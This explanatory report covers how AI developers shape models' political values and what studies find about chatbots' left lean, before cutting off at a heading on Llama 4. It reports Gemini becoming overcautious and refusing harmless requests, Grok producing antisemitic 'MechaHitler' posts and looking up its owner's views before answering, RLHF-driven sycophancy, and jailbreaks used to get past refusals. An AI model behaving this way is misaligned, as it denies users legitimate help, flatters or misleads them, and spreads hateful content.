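# Partisan backlash against AI models' values and its effect on alignment research

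## How developers choose a model's values, and how politics can reach that choice

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on such models, and the companies behind them decide how the models handle contested moral and political questions. Politicians, mostly in the United States, have begun to attack those decisions through purchasing rules, consumer-protection law, investigations and public criticism. This political pressure could disrupt AI safety work, because developers use the same techniques to shape how a model talks about abortion, to make it honest, and to make it refuse to help with a biological weapon.

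Researchers use the term "value alignment" for choosing the aims, principles and limits an AI system should follow and making the system act on them. The definition doesn't specify who chooses. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment methods are tools with no purpose of their own. The training that stops a model from giving out bomb-making instructions could also stop it from recounting a historical event. Developers can't leave the choice of values to a sufficiently intelligent model either. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs to make, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

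### One question on its way through a model

A developer has five chances to affect how a model answers a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and the first comes long before anyone asks the question.

Training starts with a huge collection of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. Developers first filter out duplicates, personal details and pornography, using both crude rules, such as counting obscene words on a page, and classifiers (models that sort text into good and bad). These filters can affect what a model learns about abortion even if they never mention it. A word count could remove a patients' forum along with the pornography, and a classifier that favours newspapers over sermons would change which arguments appear most often in the training text. Ball and Hackemann rate data selection as the most expensive place to intervene and also the deepest,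 since a model cannot reproduce information missing from its training text unless somebody supplies it later. Politics can also influence the data without the developer knowing. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had so heavily shaped the available Chinese text.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers, what it refuses and how it behaves. In a common method, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model then learns to produce answers that score well. Suppose one answer on abortion sets out the arguments of both camps and another calls abortion a settled right. A rater has to choose between them, and the developer decides who the raters are and what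 instructions they follow. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's early guidelines for ChatGPT had a section on what to do when a user raises a "culture war" topic, with abortion among the examples. The raters' preferences also affect answers to questions they never saw, because the reward model scores those answers too.

Collecting comparisons takes time and money, so developers also write down the values they want. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own drafts against a list of principles, and developers use the resulting preferences in training. They can then begin to change a model's values by editing the list, without a new round of raters. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives some of the traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is that Claude should "provide information or discuss different perspectives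 without expressing personal opinions or taking sides" on issues including abortion rights, gun control and immigration.

A fuller statement of this kind is a model specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. (Anthropic calls its own a constitution.) Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should by default describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should answer clearly that slavery is wrong. A person who regards abortion as killing would group it with slavery, and so would a person who regards a ban on abortion as a violation of women's basic rights. Abortion would seem to belong with euthanasia, but to keep the model neutral on it, the developer has to overrule both of them. OpenAI keeps revising the document; its *Model Release Notes*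 describe an August 2026 update that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, among other things.

After training, a company can still influence a model's behavior through the system prompt, the instructions it places before a user's conversation and can change without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Prompts* gives the wording for Claude's website and apps. Updates to these prompts don't apply to customers who build their own products on Claude through its programming interface. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it trains the model to be politically even-handed and reinforces this with explicit instructions in the system prompt. It said the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Because an edit takes little work and has an immediate effect, the system prompt is the obvious place to respond quickly to a political complaint.

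System prompts also cover events after training. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the prompt of Claude Opus 5 about American export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for almost three weeks. In the passage, Anthropic instructs Claude to treat the controls, a government action against the company itself, like any other current political topic and to give a fair account without personal opinions.

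Finally, a separate classifier may check the model's output and block it. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists saw Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A filter for medical or sexual content could similarly block an answer about abortion pills, even though the model still produces it.

### What a neutral developer still has to decide

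A developer that wants its model to express no opinion on abortion must still decide how much room to give each position and which words to use. OpenAI wants attention to be proportional to a view's acceptance and evidential support. Evidence can settle how often a procedure causes complications but not the moral question, and acceptance depends on whether one counts Texans, Americans or people worldwide. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, but "fetus" and "unborn child" each sound loaded to some people.

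*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists unjustified refusal as one of five forms of bias, because OpenAI holds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic endorses the status quo. The others are dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, and covering one side where several are legitimate. Avoiding one form can lead to another. One of the company's test questions asks how "we" can claim to support family values without trusting women to make their own reproductive choices, and another asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A model risks dismissing the user if it objects to the framing of such questions, and amplifying the slant if it accepts it. Someone has to decide where the automated grader should draw the line. Under OpenAI's strict scoring, even the reference answers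 its staff created to illustrate objectivity do not get perfect scores.

Developers also have to decide whether a model asked for a persuasive essay against abortion should add a paragraph on the other side. Anthropic tested models by sending them matched requests from opposing political perspectives and comparing the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 scored almost the same on even-handedness, at 95% and 96%, but Claude acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its answers and Grok in 34%. Neutrality alone doesn't determine which rate is better. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* similarly acknowledges that potentially divisive political topics make it harder to align a model's outputs with what diverse users need.

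A developer must also decide whether its customers have to keep the model neutral, and mostly they do not. In OpenAI's example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should then argue that side, and the end user may not know why. A campaign group on either side of the abortion debate could presumably build a partisan chatbot in the same way, within the company's usage rules.

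Models do not always follow their developers' written specifications. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested 16 models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 adhered to its specification 79% of the time on average and did worse on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation. The test used other language models as judges, so the percentage depends partly on them. OpenAI acknowledges the gap and says that training lags behind the text and cannot cover every situation, and that a model may learn the right answer for the wrong reason and then make mistakes in new situations. A politician may therefore accurately quote a bad answer from a model even when the company is right that its specification is even-handed.

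### Four things that people call a model's values

People in political arguments tend to use "values" for four different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another or may damage it.

Political slant is the tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side, as measured by a stated test. For example, a model shows slant if it writes a better essay for abortion rights than against them. Refusals and harm rules determine what the model will not do for anyone. OpenAI's firmest rules, which no customer or user can override, forbid help with such things as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse.

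Basic dispositions, such as honesty and acceptance of human correction, shape a model's conduct on every topic. OpenAI's specification requires acceptance of correction when a model has acted against its instructions, in which case it must stop at once and report to a human. In the abortion case, an honest model would state the medical evidence accurately to a user who dislikes it, and a model that accepts correction would not resist when its developer retrains it to answer differently.

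A usage restriction is a contractual limit on what customers may do with a model, and it can apply regardless of the opinions the model expresses. A developer could, for example, ban customers from using a model to manipulate voters before an abortion referendum. OpenAI describes how the model should behave in a specification and sets limits on users in separate usage policies.

Judging by how they describe their field, alignment researchers mainly study refusals and basic dispositions, though nobody seems to have counted the papers by topic. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, says the field's guiding principle is to make models harmless, helpful and honest. He treats political slant as a topic within fairness research, alongside gender and racial bias. Ball and Hackemann describe a field busy with an arms race against jailbreaks,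 prompts that trick a model past its refusals. Lawyers and policy staff do most of the work on usage restrictions.

Hagendorff, however, denies that a model's political slant can be separated from the rest of its values. He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because harm avoidance and inclusion are progressive priorities and because denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives, are absent from the developers' guidelines. He concludes that researchers who treat a left-leaning slant as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

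Hagendorff's argument is strongest on questions of fact. A model that reports the evidence on vaccines will displease people who reject it, and a developer cannot honestly fix that by adding balance. The argument is much weaker on abortion. Opponents of abortion also appeal to harm, and they count the fetus among the victims, so instructing a model to be harmless does not settle who can be harmed. If Hagendorff is right, political pressure against slant is also pressure against rules on honesty and harm. If he is wrong, a developer could even out its model's answers on abortion without changing the safety training. Measurement is needed to determine whether models lean politically and whether alignment training makes them do so.

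### From a disputed answer to a change in research

The suspected chain of harm begins when a model gives an answer that one party finds outrageous. Politicians respond with criticism, an investigation or a threat to withhold contracts. The company then edits a system prompt, retrains the model, publishes a test, or waits for the dispute to pass. As a result, its researchers do less alignment work, or different work. A manager might move staff from studying deception to measuring political balance. A researcher might drop a project on how training instils moral views because any result would make headlines. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or research because they fear punishment, even though no one has forbidden it.

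Political backlash can fail to affect alignment research at any step between the two. For example, a one-line edit to a prompt may satisfy the critics without affecting the research. Any effect on research is also hard to observe, because part of the harm would be studies that nobody carried out.

Partisan backlash could affect alignment research in three ways, each requiring different evidence. Research could shrink, which would show up as fewer papers, smaller teams or abandoned tests. Companies could redirect it, changing the topics while the total effort stays the same. Or companies could disclose more, publishing specifications, prompts and test results to defend themselves. These outcomes can occur together. For example, a company that releases a new test of political bias has disclosed more, and may have taken people off other work to build it.

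China is an extreme case of redirection. According to Ball and Hackemann, its internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline. About half of the questions it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Such pressure creates a lot of alignment work, but the state sets its goals. American officials have nothing like this power, and Ball and Hackemann expect the Constitution to be a legal obstacle to a censorship mandate.

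An early American example, Anthropic's publication of its test of political even-handedness in November 2025, looks more like disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of unusually strong political pressure. In July, President Trump had signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since early 2024, however, and had reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. The timing therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the pressure caused the publication. It may have made the publication earlier or larger, but to show that, one would have to know what the company had planned before July. One would also have to know what work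 its staff put aside to tell whether other research was displaced.

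## Whether models lean politically and whether alignment training causes it

Most tests of political slant find that most chatbots lean left, but the tests disagree widely about how much. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in ten thousand ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Eight months later, the Washington Post found that one of the company's models gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Both figures could be accurate, because the testers asked different questions and counted different things.

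### Questionnaires and forced choices

At first, researchers tested models' politics with questionnaires written for people. A model reads a statement, for example that pride in one's country of birth is foolish because nobody chooses it, and must agree or disagree. A formula then turns the answers into a position on a political scale. *How Chatbots became Political* recounts that the machine-learning researcher David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 models. The models came out left of centre and more libertarian than authoritarian. Newer models give similar results. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes a project that gave one political test to 16 leading models dozens of times. Fifteen consistently scored on the left, and changing the order or wording of the questions made almost no difference.

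Even a consistent questionnaire score may not reflect what users see, since few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) cites earlier work in which models refused some items, gave invalid answers, or answered differently when the formatting changed. The questionnaire's author also decides where the centre is. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German service that compares a voter's answers with the positions of actual parties. The models favoured left-leaning parties, especially the larger models, though the language of the questions also affected the result. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same link between size and left-leaning answers in a test of seven models in 14 languages.

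Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. These leanings were weaker in districts that heavily favoured the other party, but they persisted. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

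Most developers train their models to describe the options and leave the decision to the user, which Convovo's prompt forbids. A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is, because a model that slightly favours one party in every race may name that party almost every time. Some of the difference may come from web searches. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Even with these reservations, two leading models gave opposite answers to the same question, so it's no longer safe to assume that all AI models share a single slant.

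### Open questions judged by the public

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and two Stanford political scientists, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked the public to judge the kind of answers that users receive. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and gave 180,126 assessments of their slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a summary by Westwood's own group, Polarization Research Lab, reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and that they saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

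The lean did not appear on every topic. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

This study is hard to dismiss because raters from both parties saw a lean. If only Republicans had seen one, their own politics might have explained it. But the raters judged how an answer seemed to them, and people of both parties could perceive a true statement as partisan if they mostly hear it from one party. Hall acknowledges in the Stanford GSB article that users' perceptions have weaknesses as a measure.

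The three researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent and used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. People found these answers less biased and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A short instruction does not change what a model has learned, so part of the perceived slant must come from how models present answers by default.

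The Washington Post's test of June 2026 also examined free-text answers. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the Post queried six chatbots through their APIs, with no information about the user and a 30-word limit, and classified the arguments in each answer as left- or right-leaning. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and arguments from both sides in 57%. Grok 4.3 produced more right-leaning answers than any other model but still argued only for the left more often than only for the right.

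The word limit probably made the models look more slanted than they do in normal use, because it's hard to present both sides in 30 words. But the limit cannot explain the whole result, since Gemini did present both sides under the same limit.

### Paired requests and the companies' own tests

In November 2025, Anthropic published an even-handedness test that uses matched requests, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. Anthropic sent each model 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, slightly ahead of Grok 4 and Anthropic's two models, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

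A high score means that people on both sides get similar help when they ask for it. It is weak evidence of how a model answers users who don't take a side, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still give a left-leaning answer to every open question. The method also works badly for questions of fact, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both answers, and a truthful model can't supply that if the evidence is lopsided. Anthropic also gave every topic equal weight, so the average could hide a strong lean on a few prominent issues.

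OpenAI's test from the previous month has five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model scored the answers for the company's five forms of bias on a scale from 0 to 1 (most biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

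OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01% of responses show political bias comes from applying the same grader to a sample of real traffic. The sample includes every kind of request, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If, hypothetically, one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. The estimate therefore indicates how often an average user encounters political bias, but not how ChatGPT handles a political question such as one about abortion.

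MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, rejected OpenAI's suggestion that bias mainly appears when the user's language is charged. Its researchers had asked plain questions, such as which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and requested a one-word answer followed by an explanation. That format pushes a model towards picking a side, though it could still have answered "both" or set out each party's case in the explanation.

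### Where AI graders put the centre

Both companies used AI models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. However, models that agree may still share an error, and there is some evidence of one.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played political conflicts, such as a friend's argument about a city's policy on immigrants. Three AI judges rated the answers from −100 (fully right-leaning) to +100 (fully left-leaning). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The judges also gave a score of 15.5 to a text written to be balanced. If that is the real centre, Claude, at 25, was only about nine points to the left of it, and Grok was about 23 points to the right.

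That would matter a good deal, but it depends on a single control text, which may itself have leaned left. The AI judges are the more likely source of bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning. An AI judge that does this would exaggerate a left lean in the answers it grades, but it could not have created the lean that Westwood's human raters saw.

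### Why tests of the same products disagree

Outside testers usually reach a model through its programming interface, where the company's system prompt for its app does not apply. Companies can test something closer to the product, but Anthropic's comparison ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic found that these prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's score of 89% may understate ChatGPT's even-handedness. The tests also used different model versions, with the Post examining GPT-5.5 and OpenAI evaluating GPT-5 models. OpenAI's evaluation excluded web search, while Convovo's result may partly depend on it.

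The studies differ most in what they count as bias. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, and a later Grok named Republicans 92% of the time. These results would be compatible even if the model had not changed between the tests, because the first measures how well it helps both sides and the second measures which side it picks under pressure. The paired prompts are relevant to a student who wants help with a conservative essay. Westwood's study and the Post's matter more to someone who worries about voters asking a chatbot to explain gun control.

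All these tests are also run without telling the model anything about the user. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, gave 25 models descriptions of the person asking and found that the facts in the answers could vary with the description. The answers a particular user sees may therefore lean differently than published scores indicate.

### Whether the lean comes before or after post-training

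If alignment training causes the slant, it should be missing from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not gone through post-training. Early evidence pointed that way. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were more right-leaning and moved left after fine-tuning.

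Later comparisons found smaller and less consistent changes. In *PoliticsBench*, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 and the post-trained version 26.1. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, and in several cases it reversed the lean, for example on stay-at-home parenting.

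Base models are hard to test for political lean because they continue a text and often don't answer a yes-or-no question. If their answers scatter, the average falls near the political centre. A model can then seem to acquire political views in post-training when it has only learned to answer consistently.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.4 million documents from the training data of three families of open models and used AI classifiers to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

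| Training text | Model | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3 | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
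| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3 | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Post-training text contains less political material than pre-training text, but that material leans much more heavily to the left. The true imbalance may be larger, because a check against human labels found that the classifiers missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. A separate count of articles by their outlets' known leaning also showed a leftward tilt in three of the pre-training sets.

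Ceron and colleagues then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice services, in 72 versions each, and repeated every version 30 times. OLMo 3 leaned in the same directions before and after post-training. Across eight policy issues, the correlation between the text's stance and the model's was already 0.91 for the base model and its late pre-training text, and 0.96 after training on example conversations. Eight issues are not many, and a correlation doesn't prove that changing the text would change the model. But alignment training can't have caused a lean that was there beforehand. At most, it strengthened OLMo's lean or made it easier to see.

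The effect of post-training may also depend on the details of a developer's method. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to call a claim false when the person posting it has a lower-status job, a bias unrelated to party. One published training recipe created this bias, while Meta's own recipe, applied to the same base model, did not, though the effect was smaller than one percentage point. Similarly, a finding about OLMo's politics may not hold for ChatGPT, and outsiders cannot check because they have no access to ChatGPT's base model.

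### Reward models, truthfulness and the raters

Human raters could also cause a political lean. If the people who compare answers hold progressive views, or follow instructions that favour such views, the reward model would pass their preferences on to the main model. Fulay and colleagues tested three ready-made reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

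Those reward models had learned from subjective preferences, so Fulay and colleagues trained new ones only to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of statements, covering scientific facts, facts about people and places, common misconceptions, and everyday knowledge. They removed the political statements they found, which made up at most about 2% of any collection. In 11 of 12 combinations of collection and model size, the reward model still preferred left-leaning statements. Differences in style between true and false statements explained little of this, except perhaps for the everyday facts, and the cause remained unknown. One weakness is that the AI model GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements used in the test and may have phrased one side's more attractively.

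*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible cause. Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, and the paper shows that the reward model keeps some of the language model's values. The researchers asked ten reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. When the researchers trained their own reward models, the difference was surprisingly durable.

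Fulay and colleagues built all their truth-trained reward models on Pythia, which was trained on The Pile. Of the four pre-training collections that Ceron and colleagues examined, The Pile had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text. The lean may therefore have come from Pythia's pre-training text rather than from the truthfulness training, but this is only a guess. Pythia was the one model whose measured stances did not correlate significantly with its training text, partly because it gave so many invalid answers.

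The evidence on raters is thinner, and none of these studies could examine the people the commercial companies employ. Elle compared the preferences of seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, who are unlikely to be the group that critics of "woke AI" have in mind. But the measure compares distributions of opinion, so a reward model with no firm preferences might resemble whichever group disagrees most internally. The finding therefore does not refute Fulay and colleagues' result.

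Raters could also distort a model without pushing it consistently left or right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats their bias as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Training on such preferences would shift a model's answers toward each user's own politics. That fits OpenAI's finding that charged liberal and conservative questions both make answers less balanced, but it does not explain why the liberal ones have a larger effect.

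### Whether an aligned model has to lean left

Hagendorff argues that aligned models must lean left. He starts from the many studies that have found such a lean, conceding that a lot of them use poor methods but finding their number convincing. He then says that post-training, not just internet text, appears to introduce the slant. To explain why, he cites research that associates liberals with openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments with lower inequality, less military spending and better public health. He infers that any ethics centred on avoiding harm will tend to favour the left, and so will a model trained to be harmless. He doesn't want developers to correct this lean, because he thinks genuine neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm.

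Later evidence weakens his explanation of the lean. The base models of OLMo and Qwen leaned left before any harmlessness training, so that training can't be the only cause. The research on governments also gives him less support than he needs, because it reports correlations. Its ranking also depends on which harms one counts, and a conservative could choose different ones.

On honesty, he cites Fulay and colleagues and suggests that their reward models leaned left because they had learned to follow scientific consensus on matters such as climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit this explanation very well. In the truth-trained reward models, the left lean was strongest on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. On climate change, it was not measurably stronger than on the baseline topic. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored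 higher. If scientific consensus were driving the lean, one would expect it to be stronger on climate change than on labour unions.

Hagendorff also says that developers don't instruct their models to honour tradition, but Anthropic has published a list of traits used in training that includes a commitment to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Such an instruction may have little effect, given that Claude Opus 4.8 argued only for the left in 43% of the Post's answers and, by The Decoder's figures, never only for the right. But Anthropic's example shows that developers can choose to include one.

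"Inevitability" is the hardest part of Hagendorff's claim to defend, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers, and there is no sign that Google had to give up harmlessness or honesty to do so. Hagendorff could reply with Grok, the model furthest to the right in *PoliticsBench*. The Decoder blames Grok's racist and antisemitic statements on deliberate neglect of safety guidelines by its developer, xAI. Grok shows that a company can drop a left lean and safety rules together, but Gemini suggests that removing the lean doesn't require dropping the rules.

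A narrower version of the argument still holds. Where the evidence clearly favours one side, an honest model will agree with that side more often, and people will see this as a slant. Rules against hate speech and exclusion also overlap more with liberal priorities than with conservative ones. Neither point explains why a model should take the left's side on union membership or the minimum wage.

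### How much of the complaint the measurements support

Conservative critics are right that most leading chatbots have leaned left on contested American questions. The lean appears in questionnaires, role-play and free-text answers, and Democrats notice it too. Part of it may reflect facts that one party disputes, and AI graders probably overstate its size, but neither explains why human raters of both parties found answers about values slanted. The complaint no longer applies to every chatbot. Gemini is close to balanced on the Post's test, and Grok 4.7 leaned heavily to the right on the one test it has been given.

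The charge that companies put the slant there on purpose has much less support. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model, Arya, "with Christian values and conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Since a company that wants a conservative chatbot can end up with that result, left-leaning answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are poor evidence of what their staff intended. Training text would explain Arya's slant better than intent would, and so would training on the output of other companies' models, which The Decoder suggests as a reason for Grok 4.3's results.

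Companies are responsible for some of the slant even if they didn't intend it. They choose the example conversations for post-training, where Ceron and colleagues found the most lopsided text, and they decide whether to add the kind of neutrality instruction that worked in Westwood's study. A company could show how much its training contributes by running the same political test on its base model and after each later training stage, then publishing all the scores. Of the three model families Ceron and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 was open enough for outsiders to do this.

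## Public controversies and what companies changed after them

Researchers measure slant across thousands of answers, but a political controversy usually starts with a screenshot of one answer. That answer may not be typical of the model, and its cause may be unrelated to the training that produced the model's overall slant. Since 2024, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic have faced such controversies. Their responses ranged from deleting a line in a prompt to suspending a product feature for six months.

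### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Within three weeks, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943, American founding fathers, popes or Vikings were posting pictures of Black and Asian people in those roles.

Image models learn from captioned pictures, and if most of the chief executives in those pictures are white men, the model will draw white men. Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote in a blog post that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He did not describe the tuning itself, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told the Washington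 Post that Google might be adding terms for ethnic diversity to users' requests behind the scenes. If she was right, at least part of the problem lay in software around the image model, which is much easier to change than what the model has learned.

Conservative commentators spread the pictures. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, called Google's programming racist. People of any politics could object to a picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform, and Google did not defend the results. It stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, within days of the first widely shared posts, and Raghavan's explanation followed a day later. The next week, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the failures were unacceptable and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google restored pictures of people at the end of August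 with a new image model, at first only for paying customers.

Politicians kept citing the pictures long after Google withdrew them. Vice President JD Vance brought up a Black George Washington in a speech in Paris in February 2025, and Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" cited the altered popes, founding fathers and Vikings. A fault in Google's image generator thus helped justify the order's conditions for every company's language models.

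### Grok's prompts and its owner's promises

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on Musk's social network X. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often promoted the claim that the country's white farmers face genocide. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to direct it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

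Musk himself started the next dispute in June, when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer objectively false, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. A few days later he announced a plan to have Grok rewrite all human knowledge, removing errors and adding what was missing, and then to retrain it on the result. He also asked X users for divisive facts that were politically incorrect but true.

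That plan would have changed the pre-training text, but the change visible to the public in July was to the prompt. Over the weekend of 5 July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts. xAI deleted many of them and removed the line about political incorrectness the same day.

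Four days later, xAI apologised and gave a different cause, an update to code that fed instructions to the bot on X and was separate from the language model. For 16 hours, Grok had been given old instructions to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI removed that code. The explanation is plausible, since a bot that imitates extremists will sound extreme, but outsiders couldn't check it. It also showed a limit of xAI's promise in May to publish Grok's prompts, because people who read a published prompt won't see instructions that reach the model by another route.

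xAI released Grok 4 during the same week. Willison and other users found that when they asked for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded with another prompt edit, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

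In September 2025, The New York Times reported on a test that put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its prompt. It found that by 11 July, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. In one case, Musk disliked Grok's statement that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation and promised a fix by morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead. A prompt edit can therefore shift a model's political answers overnight, although xAI could not do this reliably in July 2025.

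### Llama 4 and Robby Starbuck

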